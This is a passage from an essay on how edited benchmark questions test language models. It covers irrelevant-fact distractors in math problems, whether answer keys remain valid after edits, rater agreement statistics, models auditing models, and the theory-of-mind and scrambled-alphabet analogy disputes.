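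This complicates the Gricean defence. A pupil who uses every number might be making a reasonable guess about what the teacher wants, or might not have understood the story, and would give the same answer either way. Teachers and education researchers use distractors partly to find pupils who haven't understood. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026), which applies Grice's maxims to questions about images, describes distractors as a way to diagnose whether a learner can attend only to the cues that serve the goal. On that view, filtering out the extra number is the task, so including it isn't a failure of communication.

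People can also be distracted when there is no message to interpret. In the flanker task, a psychology experiment, participants respond to a target letter surrounded by other letters. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that they become slower and less accurate as the distractors increase. Participants don't try to infer what the other letters were meant to convey, so some human distraction comes from limited attention.

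### Irrelevant facts in real documents

The main reply to the Gricean defence is that a useful reasoner has to cope with irrelevant facts anyway. An accountant looking for one payment in a year of invoices can't assume that every figure matters. *BanglaMATH* (2025), a set of school problems in Bangla, includes distractors for this reason. Adding two distractors lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%.

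Lee and colleagues tested this at a larger scale with NoisyBench, which adds irrelevant material to 11 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without added material, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat history and 48.0 with text that a model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These averages are harmonic means, so very low scores on a few benchmarks can lower them a lot. On AIME competition problems, Gemini's score fell only from 87.7% to between 81% and 84%, depending on the material added. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the text written to resemble the question lowered its score from 84% to 33%.

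Nobody chose the accountant's invoices with the accountant's question in mind, so a reader has no reason to assume that every detail in them is relevant. But the person who wrote the problem about Oliver's kiwis knew what it would ask, so a reader could reasonably assume that the small kiwis were mentioned for a reason. A model could therefore sensibly ignore facts in a folder of invoices and use the same kind of fact in a word problem. Testers who want to know how models handle messy documents would learn more by putting distractors in messy documents. But a model that will face careless or misleading writers should also be able to handle an odd remark, so an unnatural question can be a fair test of robustness even if it is a poor test of reasoning.

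### GSM-DC, a controlled test

Yang, Huang and their colleagues built the GSM-DC benchmark to measure how the number of irrelevant facts affects a model. Their program draws a network of quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. It marks the route to the answer and adds other quantities off that route. Nothing on the route depends on the added quantities, so they can't affect the answer. The program then turns the whole network into sentences and shuffles them.

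They gave six models problems that took two to five steps to solve and contained between one and 15 distractors. At five steps, the share of Grok-3-Beta's solutions with every step correct fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. This scoring is strict, and the accuracy of the models' final answers fell considerably less. They also report that errors grow as a power of the number of distractors, with an exponent of about 0.49 for Grok at five steps. That exponent can't fit the figures above, because going from one distractor to 15 would multiply Grok's error rate of 57% by almost four, to more than 100%.

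The problems are far from natural. A typical sentence is "The number of each Arts Campus's T&T Supermarket equals 3." The answer key also keeps numbers small by starting again from zero after 4, as a clock does after 12, so 4 × 4 makes 1. But the problems with one distractor are just as strange as those with 15, so strangeness alone can't explain why scores were lower with 15. The Gricean defence is also weaker here, because a long, shuffled list of facts doesn't look like the work of a helpful speaker.

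The training results suggest that the weakness arises when a model has seen only problems in which every fact matters, and so learns to treat every fact as relevant. After training on problems without distractors, Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, got every step right on 82% of new problems of similar length without distractors, but on only 36% of those with them. After training on problems with many distractors instead, it still scored 82% without distractors, but 78% with them. Different training examples can therefore correct the weakness without making the model better at ordinary problems. On problems longer than any in its training, however, it scored only 19% with distractors, so it hadn't learned a fully general way to find the relevant facts.

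### Does a warning help?

Warning a model that some facts may be irrelevant can test the Gricean explanation. If the model uses the extra number only because facts in a question are usually meant to be used, the warning removes that reason, and accuracy should return almost to its original level. If the model can't distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones, the warning should help little, or make it discard facts it needs.

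Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, the paper that introduced GSM-IC, tried this. With step-by-step prompting, accuracy was 95.0% on problems without distractors and 72.4% with them. When the prompt added that the model could feel free to ignore irrelevant information, accuracy rose to 77.8%. The warning thus recovered

(77.8 − 72.4) / (95.0 − 72.4) ≈ 24%

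of the loss. A mistaken assumption of relevance might account for that quarter, but most of the errors survived an explicit statement that the assumption was false. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini did better on GSM-IC when told to ignore irrelevant content.

Even if a warning fully restored accuracy, some doubt would remain, because the warning might simply make a model read more carefully. Evidence from newer models is limited. Lee and colleagues report that prompting rarely helped on NoisyBench, but they tested only three open models and used a method for finding information in long collections of text instead of a plain warning. On grade-school problems, the strongest models have little lost accuracy for a warning to restore. OpenAI's o3 lost less than two points when Sun and colleagues added sentences with irrelevant numbers.

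The closest recent experiment, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), tested a different kind of bad question. It gave models nine pairs of engineering problems, each with one sound version and one that contradicted itself. Without a warning, Claude Opus 5 rejected only three of the nine flawed versions. When the prompt told it to check for flaws and gave it a way to report them, it rejected all nine. The model evidently could find the flaws but usually hadn't acted on them, as the Gricean explanation would predict of a reader who trusts the person asking.

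The warning also made five models each reject one to three of the nine sound problems. With it, Opus 5 handled both versions correctly in all nine pairs, up from two, but GPT-5.5 fell from seven pairs to four. A warning about irrelevant facts could similarly cause errors on the original questions, where every fact matters, so testers who use one need to try it on those questions too.

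## Is the answer key still right after the edit?

When an edit makes some of the answer keys wrong, those questions can account for nearly all of a model's lost accuracy. Let *v* be the share of edited questions with a valid key, *a* the model's accuracy on those questions, and *q* the share of the remaining questions on which its answer happens to match the key. Its score is then

observed accuracy = *v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *q*

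Suppose a model scored 95% on the original questions. After the edit, the answer key is still correct for 70% of the questions. The model gets 94% of those right but matches the key on only 20% of the others. Its score is 0.7 × 94 + 0.3 × 20 = 71.8%, which is 23.2 points lower than before. Questions with correct keys account for 0.7 points of that drop, and those with incorrect keys account for 22.5.

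The testers see only the 71.8%. If they knew that 70% of the keys were valid but knew nothing about *q*, the model's accuracy on the questions with valid keys could be anywhere from 60% to 100%. If 90% of the keys were valid, it would have to be between 69% and 80%, a loss of at least 15 points. A rough estimate of *v* can therefore be enough to tell whether a lower score reflects a real drop in the model's accuracy.

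GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% when Mirzadeh and colleagues added distractor clauses. Many of the answer keys would have to be invalid to explain the whole drop. If GPT-4o's accuracy on questions with valid keys had not changed and it matched a fifth of the invalid keys, 42% of the keys would have to be invalid. If it matched none of the invalid keys, the figure would be about a third.

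The team checked samples from their templates but describe no separate check of the distractor clauses. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly, but this rule would miss many wrong keys. If a clause did change the answer, two of the 25 models could still match the old key by answering as if the clause weren't there, and the question would not be flagged for review.

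### An audit of the distractor questions

The team never released the distractor set, so nobody else can inspect those keys. The 2026 rerun, in which GPT-4o and two Claude models lost almost no accuracy once the debatable distractors were removed, therefore had to use a substitute set. Claude Opus 4.6 added a plausible but irrelevant statement containing a number to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, ten from each of the 100 templates, with the three distractor problems printed in the original paper as a guide. After malformed results were discarded, 945 questions remained.

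They then asked Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to label each added statement as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labeled only 117 of the 945 statements, about one in eight, as truly irrelevant, and the main results use those. One statement that passed described "a bulk discount of 15% off for purchases of 50 or more anchors" in a problem about a smaller purchase. One that failed said that, after a review, three of Qasim's baskets counted for two points each, not three. This would lower Qasim's total by three points, so an answer key that ignores the review is probably wrong.

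The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the standard eight worked examples. On the unaudited questions, the drop was almost the same as in 2024. On the 117 audited questions, the drop was between zero and two points, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero for any of the three models. The researchers conclude that the models had reasonably guessed that the extra facts might matter.

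With 117 questions and an accuracy of about 95%, chance alone can move a score by about four points in either direction, and somewhat more here because some questions share a template. A measured drop of two points is therefore consistent with a true drop of about six, but not with one of 30.

The way the 117 were chosen is a bigger problem. The audit rejected any statement that a reasonable solver *might* use, which is a stricter standard than key validity. One rejected statement about some items reads "last month they were on sale for €12 each". Most careful readers working out today's cost would ignore last month's price, so the key is probably right and a model that uses the €12 has made a mistake. Liam's school supplies problem, where o1-preview used last year's prices, has the same form. Rejecting such statements removes the most tempting distractors along with the bad keys, and removing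 either would raise scores.

If GPT-4o scored about 63% on all 945 questions, as it did in 2024, and about 94% on the 117 that GPT-5.5 did not reject, it must have matched the key on about 59% of the 828 that GPT-5.5 rejected. Either many of those keys were correct, or GPT-4o often ignored statements that it should have used.

The result also holds with the more lenient auditor, Opus 4.6, which kept 36% of the statements, or about 340. The drops on those were still indistinguishable from zero, even though GPT-5.5 had rejected at least 220 of them. So the large drop came from the roughly 600 questions that Opus also rejected. The rerun doesn't show how many of those had a wrong key and how many just had a tempting wrong answer. It used only models, and the direct way to find out would be to give the questions to careful people and count how many arrive at the key.

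### Agreement beyond chance

The two auditors' labels had a *Cohen's kappa* (κ) of 0.32. This statistic measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate and 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial, so 0.32 is low.

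The low κ mostly reflects a difference in how strict the two auditors were. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the statements and Opus kept 36%. If both had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed 61% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same statements. Assuming that κ refers to the decision to keep or reject, they agreed on about 73%. But two raters with such different rates can't agree on more than 76%, which caps κ at about 0.40. The same arithmetic implies that Opus accepted roughly 100 of the 117 statements that GPT-5.5 kept, so they largely agreed on which distractors were safest.

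Raw agreement can be misleading when most items get the same label, because raters who usually choose that label will often agree by chance. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), two people judged whether model-written explanations had support in the evidence. They agreed on 88% of items, and κ was 0.77. In *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024), several people checked edited GSM8K problems. Their raw agreement was slightly higher, at 90%, but the chance-corrected figure was much lower, at 0.567. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on 48% of items in the first study and about 77% in the second.

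The 0.567 is a *Krippendorff's alpha* (α), which works for any number of raters and allows some to skip items:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between raters, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On labels like these, Krippendorff's α can be read much like κ.

Neither statistic can show that the raters are right, since two people with the same misconception would agree perfectly. Both statistics also depend on the standard the raters apply. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, a language model paraphrased 50 explanations in ways meant to be harmless. A human check found 36 of them valid under a strict standard and 43 under a lenient one. If these had been test questions, *v* would be 0.72 under the strict standard and 0.86 under the lenient one.

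### What human checkers reject

People who check machine-made edits often reject a large share of them. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used adversarial attacks to change the words or sentence structure of texts from five language tasks, such as judging sentiment. Five crowd workers who had passed a test on ordinary examples then labelled each text. A text was kept only if at least four of the five gave it its original label.

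Wang and colleagues report that around 90% of the attacks' output was invalid or ambiguous, but by their own breakdown, people rejected a smaller share of what they read. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the texts, mostly for failing to fool other models or changing too many words. Of the texts that crowd workers read, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label. Without the human step, a tester would have had a *v* between 0.3 and 0.5.

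Agreement among the workers, measured with a version of κ for more than two raters, rose from 0.11–0.38, depending on the task, to 0.44–0.67 after filtering. Some of that rise is automatic, because the four-vote rule removes the texts that people disagree about.

The benchmark was still hard with valid answer keys. DeBERTa, one of the strongest models of the time, averaged 92.7 on the ordinary tasks and 60.9 on the filtered ones. But the word and sentence attacks had also passed a filter that kept only texts that fooled several models, so the drop is larger than a random sample of valid edits would produce.

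Wang and colleagues had no human check for distractors, such as a random web link or the words "and true is true" added to the end of a sentence, because they treated these edits as valid by definition. That is reasonable for a web link, but it would be a serious mistake for a statement about Qasim's baskets, because a distractor about the story can change the answer.

In GSM-Plus, GPT-4 wrote eight edited versions of each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, and five trained annotators corrected the faulty ones. They revised 18.85% of the total, but the rate varied greatly with the type of edit:

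| Edit | GPT-4's versions that passed |
|---|---|
| Reword the problem | 97.5% |
| Use numbers with more digits | 92.6% |
| Swap numbers for others of similar size | 91.5% |
| Add a distractor | 88.3% |
| Remove a fact that the solver needs | 87.8% |
| Turn whole numbers into decimals or fractions | 84.2% |
| Add a step | 75.8% |
| Ask for one of the given numbers instead of the answer | 29.8% |

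The faults included distractors that changed the answer, edits that went beyond GPT-4's instructions, and wrong answers in the key. People accepted 88% of GPT-4's distractors in 2024, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of Opus 4.6's in 2026. The two sets differ, but a gap that wide suggests the standards for accepting them differed too.

Li and colleagues also had people solve a sample of the finished questions, and the solvers scored 98.75%, slightly higher than their 96.77% on the originals. If people match the key that often, very few keys can be wrong, and wrong keys could explain only about one point of GPT-4's drop from 93.3% to 85.6%. This check is useful because the solvers only have to answer each question, without deciding whether it is ambiguous.

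GPT-4's score fell from 87.4% on its own uncorrected edits to 85.6% on the corrected versions. A faulty edit doesn't always lower a model's score, because GPT-4 sometimes failed to make the requested change and left the question as easy as before. Correcting such an edit makes the question harder. An audit can therefore lower scores as well as raise them, and the rerun's result doesn't hold for every benchmark with faulty items.

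The way people choose and check items can also introduce bias. If testers review only the questions that models get wrong, they will find the bad keys that lowered scores and miss the ones that raised them. Testers who know that a strong model failed a question may also look harder for something wrong with it. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems in checking the written math solutions it edited to test models that grade reasoning. Three expert annotators checked a sample of 500 edited solutions, drawn from every type of edit, without knowing the type or the scores the models had given. Their agreement (α) was 0.82. They found 1.1% of the solutions invalid when the edit only added words such as "clearly", 3.6% when it added redundant steps, and 11.3% when it reordered the steps.

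Some edits need an expert to check them. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used GPT-5-mini to turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into false theorems, to see whether models would try to prove them. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon, and the edited version asks for a proof that the difference is 40. If an edited theorem happened to be true, a model that correctly proved it would lose credit, so a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed every problem against the original solution. The benchmark contains 504 problems from a collection of more than 600.

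The medallist also reworded the false theorems to make them more plausible, so the check made the test harder as well as cleaner. Only one person checked the problems, so there is no agreement figure to show whether a second expert would have kept the same ones. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions they can't answer from the material provided, also has no agreement figure, because a single expert reviewed 180 edits per benchmark after the model checkers had unanimously approved them.

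### Models that check models

Human checking is slow and expensive, so testers increasingly leave it to language models. But a model that misses a problem when writing an edit may miss it again when checking the edit. Hong, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs' Mathematical and Coding Competency through Ontology-Guided Interventions*, give the clearest evidence of this. They used GPT-4 to make 44 kinds of edits to a few math and coding problems, then to check whether each result was understandable, coherent and faithful to the instructions, and discard those that failed. Of those that passed, human reviewers found only 33% correct as they were. Another 36% needed minor rewording, and 31% had significant errors or should have failed the check.

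Many of the 44 edits were more open-ended than changing a name or number, so simple edits would probably produce fewer flawed questions. Still, if the testers had trusted GPT-4's check, almost a third of their questions would have been seriously flawed. Two reviewers revised each question and two others verified it, which is more scrutiny than most benchmarks get.

Using another company's model as the auditor helps with this problem, but a second can remain if the auditor resembles the model under test. If the same statement misleads both, the auditor will label it ambiguous, the testers will remove it, and the results won't include the tested model's mistake. The GSM-NoOp rerun was exposed to both problems because Opus 4.6 wrote the distractors, audited them and took the test. The main results used GPT-5.5's labels to avoid that overlap, but GPT-5.5 comes from the same company as GPT-4o,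 another of the models tested.

The Claude models also lost almost nothing on the questions that GPT-5.5 had kept, so a shared developer can't explain the whole effect. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may wrongly accept the same statements. A sample of human answers, unlike a third company's model, would remove that doubt.

Models are sometimes stricter than people. For *FaithformBench* (2026), three strong models judged whether small edits had made steps in mathematical arguments invalid, as intended. On average, they judged 97.8% of 12,784 edits successful. When four people checked 219 items, they disagreed with the models on nine, and in seven of those the models had rejected an edit that the person accepted. GPT-5.5 may likewise have rejected some good distractors. However, it is easier to tell whether a step in an argument is wrong than whether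 a reader might find a remark relevant, so models may agree with people less often about distractors.

A similar problem could arise if the model marking the answers favours its own family. In BrokenMath, GPT-5-mini wrote the false theorems and decided, by a majority of three votes, whether each model had fallen for them. GPT-5, from the same family, did best, trying to prove the false statement 29.0% of the time. The judge matched human labels on 95% of 250 responses, so favouritism could hardly explain GPT-5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.1, which fell for 70.2% of the statements. It could matter for the smaller gap between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fell for 37.5%. Petrov and colleagues used a separate small model to mark proofs of the original theorems, partly because it was independent of the leading models they tested.

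A more demanding check is for the auditor to work out the answers rather than just give an opinion. The checklist in *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, calls for recalculating the answer to the edited question. For distractors, it also calls for the answer someone would get by plausibly misusing the extra information. For Maya's burnt rolls, these answers would be 9 and 7. Writing both down makes it harder to overlook that 7 is a sensible reply.

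### A medical test with checked keys

One edit to multiple-choice questions seems to always keep the answer key correct. The tester replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes correct because all the other options are wrong. A model that has memorized the old answer can no longer select it and has to rule out the other options.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this edit to 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. A clinician then checked the edited questions and found that the new option was correct in only 68. The paper doesn't report what was wrong with the other 32, but a likely reason is that medical exams often ask for the *best* treatment or the *most likely* diagnosis. If the best drug is no longer on the list, a doctor may reasonably choose the second best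 over "none of the other answers". Without the check, a doctor who did this on those 32 questions and answered the rest correctly would have scored 68%.

On the 68 checked questions, all six models still did worse than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points. The sample is small, so the true drop for DeepSeek-R1 could be about 3 to 19 points. But large drops remained after the check, unlike in the GSM-NoOp rerun, and a few wrong answer keys that the clinician missed could not explain Llama's 38-point drop.

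The same edit is riskier without a check. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, had already applied it automatically to 13,346 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and to a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. They first filtered out questions that might not suit the new option, then treated all the remaining wrong options as "incorrect by design". The filter removed 53 of the 1,003 Spanish questions, or 5%, whereas the clinician had rejected 32% of the medical questions.

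GPT-4o's accuracy on the English MMLU questions fell from 84% to 58%. If 32% of the keys were invalid, as in the medical sample, and GPT-4o matched none of them but still got 84% of the rest right, it would score 57%. Bad keys alone could then explain the entire drop. This is a worst case, because many MMLU questions ask for a plain fact, and removing the right option leaves only wrong ones. But GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9%, much further than the same share of bad keys could explain. To find out how much of GPT-4o's drop is real, Sánchez Salido and colleagues could have people who know the subjects check a few hundred of the 13,346 questions, chosen at random. That would give a usable estimate of *v*.

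## Does the edit change only what it is meant to test?

An edited question can read naturally and have a correct answer key but still test the wrong thing. For example, using larger numbers in a word problem about a bakery can make it a test of long division too, and checking the answer key won't reveal this. Researchers have to guess what else the edited question requires, remove that requirement, and see whether the model's accuracy recovers.

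Researchers have examined this question most thoroughly in two disputes, one about stories in which a character has a false belief and the other about puzzles that use a reordered alphabet. In both, models that had done well on the familiar version did badly after a small change. Some researchers concluded that the models had only imitated the ability being tested, while others blamed something the change had introduced by accident.

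### A bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate"

Psychologists use the *unexpected-contents task* to test whether young children understand that other people can be wrong. A child looks into a crayon box, finds sweets, and is then asked what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. To answer "crayons", the child must separate their own knowledge from the other person's.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave written versions of this task to language models. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". When the story continued with Sam opening the bag and looking in, the model gave "popcorn" 100%. Kosinski concluded that the best models performed about as well as nine-year-olds. In the 2024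 published version of the study, as Hu and colleagues report, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski argued that people should either accept that the models have a theory of mind or stop trusting the tests.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, rejected that choice. He made small changes to Kosinski's stories, each of which should have stopped Sam from believing the label. GPT-3.5 continued to predict that she would believe it:

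| Change to the story | Probability of "She believes that the bag is full of chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

Ullman also edited a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. In the original, John should still think the cat is in the basket. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 94% when both containers were see-through, and 97% when the cat sat on top of the containers in plain view. It also gave 97% when Mark had phoned John to say he would move the cat.

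In another edit, both men leave the room and come back, and the question is what Mark thinks. Mark moved the cat himself, but GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to his thinking it was in the basket. This edit is the best isolated, because it requires no knowledge of glass or telephones and changes only whose belief the question is about. The result suggests that GPT-3.5 was repeating the pattern of a familiar story. The evidence was weaker when the question was where Mark would look, because the basket then led by only 54% to 43%.

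Ullman thinks that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right, such as 3 × 7, but completely fails at 213 × 261, he argues, we shouldn't average the results and conclude that it can multiply. But larger numbers also test memory, so a person who understands multiplication may fail at 213 × 261 without a pencil. Ullman acknowledges a similar problem with the cat on top of the basket, where the error might come from poor reasoning about beliefs, about the scene or about words like "on".

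One of Ullman's own results shows that a tiny unintended change can alter a model's answer to one version of a story. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 got a second question right, predicting by 58% to 36% that Sam, who was delighted to have found the bag, loved eating popcorn. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite. Ullman traced the difference to an extra space before one of the sentences, which made "chocolate" the more likely answer, by 53% to 39%. The space can't explain the 95% on the belief question.

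Natalie Shapira and colleagues later tested Ullman's edits more systematically. When the container was transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each correct only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time, so the models were usually choosing the answer on the label rather than picking at random.

### People fail some of the edits too

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind, but he didn't test people on them. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. People and models made almost no mistakes on standard false-belief stories. On the altered stories, the GPT models did poorly, as they had in earlier studies, but the 757 participants, who were each given one story, also failed on half of the alterations.

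The human participants failed half of the edits even though they presumably had a theory of mind, so failing an edit is weaker evidence that a model lacks one. A model that fails every edit still does worse than the participants, who passed the other half. Strachan and colleagues could not tell why either group failed. Both may have followed the familiar script or failed to account for what transparency implies, and some of the answer keys may have been debatable.

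The same study includes a clearer example of an unintended demand. In one *faux pas* story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 did notably worse than people on these stories, but it almost never answered that the speaker knew. It usually answered that the story didn't give enough information, which is strictly true.

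Strachan and colleagues therefore changed the question to whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every item right. They concluded that the model could work out what Lisa probably believed but had been too cautious to commit to an answer.

However, "didn't know" was the correct answer to every one of these questions, so a model that always attributed ignorance would also have scored 100%. To check for this, the team wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that they did, or neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction each time. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta that had outscored people on the original faux pas stories, answered much the same way whether the speaker seemed to know or the story gave no hint, so its high score had probably come from a tendency to answer that people didn't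 know.

### SCALPEL: adding one inference at a time

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* to find out why models fail when the container is transparent. In one of their stories, a transparent container in a freezer is full of ice cream but labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen the container before, reads the label and is delighted to have found it. The model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, and the answer scored as correct is ice cream, because she can see what is inside.

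To reach that answer, a reader has to infer several things the story leaves out: that transparent containers let people see in, that someone who reads a label is probably also looking at the container, and that someone who looks at ice cream through clear plastic will recognize it. Pi and colleagues wrote each of these steps into the story in turn. If a model had been failing at one of the steps, stating that step should raise its accuracy. They used 14 stories and ran each version 20 times, giving 280 answers per model and edit.

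| What the edited story adds or changes | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the container is "transparent") | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks at the container and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

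GPT-4's starting figure is inflated by one of the 14 stories, which it solved every time. On the other 13, it was right only 14% of the time. Explaining transparency made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container doubled GPT-4's accuracy, and it mattered little whether she looked before or after reading the label, which suggests that the order of events wasn't the main problem. The large improvement came when the edit said that she recognized the contents, although it never names them.

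Even this edit could have helped for other reasons. It adds a sentence between the label and the question, which might make the word "jam" less prominent, and it describes something in Anna's mind, which might make the model more likely to account for her point of view. Pi and colleagues tested both possibilities on GPT-4. When the edit instead said that Anna "recognizes what it says", meaning the label, the story was the same length but the added fact was useless, and accuracy was only 27%. When the edit said that she "visualizes what is inside", it mentioned her mind but not recognition, and accuracy was 56%.

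Length therefore explains little of the improvement, and mental-state words explain at most part of it. But the sentence used in the second control could have pushed some answers in the wrong direction, because someone who has just read "jam" might visualize jam. A better-chosen mental-state word might have helped more.

The performance behind the 90% figure was also somewhat uneven. When Pi and colleagues counted whole scenarios, much as Kosinski did, GPT-4 solved 11 of the 14. GPT-3.5 did barely better than guessing even with every step supplied, so it must have had some other difficulty.

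These results count against the simplest pattern-matching explanation for GPT-4. The story in which Anna recognizes the contents is no more like the classic false-belief stories than the story in which she only reads the label. If GPT-4 had been repeating the usual ending of a familiar story, it should have answered "jam" for both stories.

### Is recognizing the ice cream part of theory of mind?

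The edit was unfair if the missing step is an auxiliary task demand rather than part of the ability being tested. Pi and colleagues say their results support the argument that edits can add demands that hide an ability, but also that inferring what someone recognizes is arguably a crucial part of a theory of mind.

Working out what the physical scene allowed Anna to notice is arguably an extra demand, because false-belief tasks are meant to test whether a solver can infer what someone believes from the information they have. When it knew what Anna had noticed, GPT-4 could usually work out what she believed and therefore what pleased her. On this view, its trouble was with the earlier step of working out what she could notice.

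But working out what other people have noticed is a large part of understanding them. Developmental psychologists study children's grasp of what others can and can't see as part of the same ability. In ordinary life, usually no one tells us that a person like Anna has recognized the ice cream, so a reasoner who has to be told will often be wrong about her.

Millière and Rathkopf require an auxiliary demand to be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. This helps to separate the auxiliary steps from those that belong to theory of mind. Someone could know that clear plastic lets light through without any idea that other people have minds, but the idea that people usually come to know about what they see is a belief about minds. Explaining the plastic in the story did not improve GPT-4's performance, while explaining what Anna had seen and recognized improved it greatly. The edit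 therefore seems to have exposed a weakness in GPT-4's theory of mind, but a narrower one than Ullman's conclusion suggests. GPT-4 could use a character's knowledge to predict her attitude, but often failed to work out that she had the knowledge.

A doubtful answer key could still explain part of the result. Strawberry ice cream in a frosty tub can look a lot like frozen jam, so a sensible reader might expect Anna to trust the label. The sentence saying that she recognizes the contents rules out that reading, so it clarifies the correct answer as well as supplying an inference. According to Pi and colleagues, participants in Strachan's study also did relatively poorly on the transparent-container version. They tested no people themselves, but they suggest that the method could be used to study human readers. If people's scores also rose sharply when the story said that Anna recognized the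 contents, an unclear story would be a likely cause of some of GPT-4's errors.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

The second dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with university students on four kinds of analogy. GPT-3 often matched or outperformed the students. One of the four kinds was the *letter-string analogy*, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised as a small, self-contained setting for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

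Puzzles like this appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have learned them from its training data. Critics therefore turned to *counterfactual tasks*, an idea introduced in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). These keep the reasoning of a familiar task but change an assumption people take for granted, so a general method should still work. GPT-4 and the other models in that study mostly did better than chance on the counterfactual versions but worse than on the familiar ones.

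For letter strings, the obvious assumption to change is the order of the alphabet. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) put the 26 letters in a random order that starts with x y l k w b f z t n j r q a h.

In this alphabet, if x y l k becomes x y l w, then t n j r should become t n j q. Hodel and West also made the steps two places long, so that if x y l k becomes x y l b, t n j r should become t n j a. GPT-3 was right less than 10% of the time on four of the six problem types. The exceptions were deleting a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, neither of which requires finding a new letter. The 121 students tested did about as well on the new problems as on the originals. Webb, who saw the GPT-3 results before Hodel and West tested any people, had expected people to find the new problems much harder too.

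GPT-3's accuracy already fell on most problem types when Hodel and West used larger steps in the ordinary alphabet, so the new alphabet wasn't the only cause of the drop. Combining larger steps with a new alphabet made the test harder to interpret, though they also reported results for each stage.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, changed the alphabet more gradually. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and kept each step at one place in the alphabet. They tested 136 people, recruited online, and three models. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people were right 75% of the time, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People's accuracy stayed fairly constant as the alphabet became stranger, while the models' accuracy declined and then fell sharply on the symbols.

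Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the order of the new alphabets, by asking which letter came just before or after a given one. In every alphabet, GPT-4 named the next letter at least 99% of the time and the previous one at least 93% of the time. It apparently understood the new order but couldn't use it in an analogy.

### Was counting the problem?

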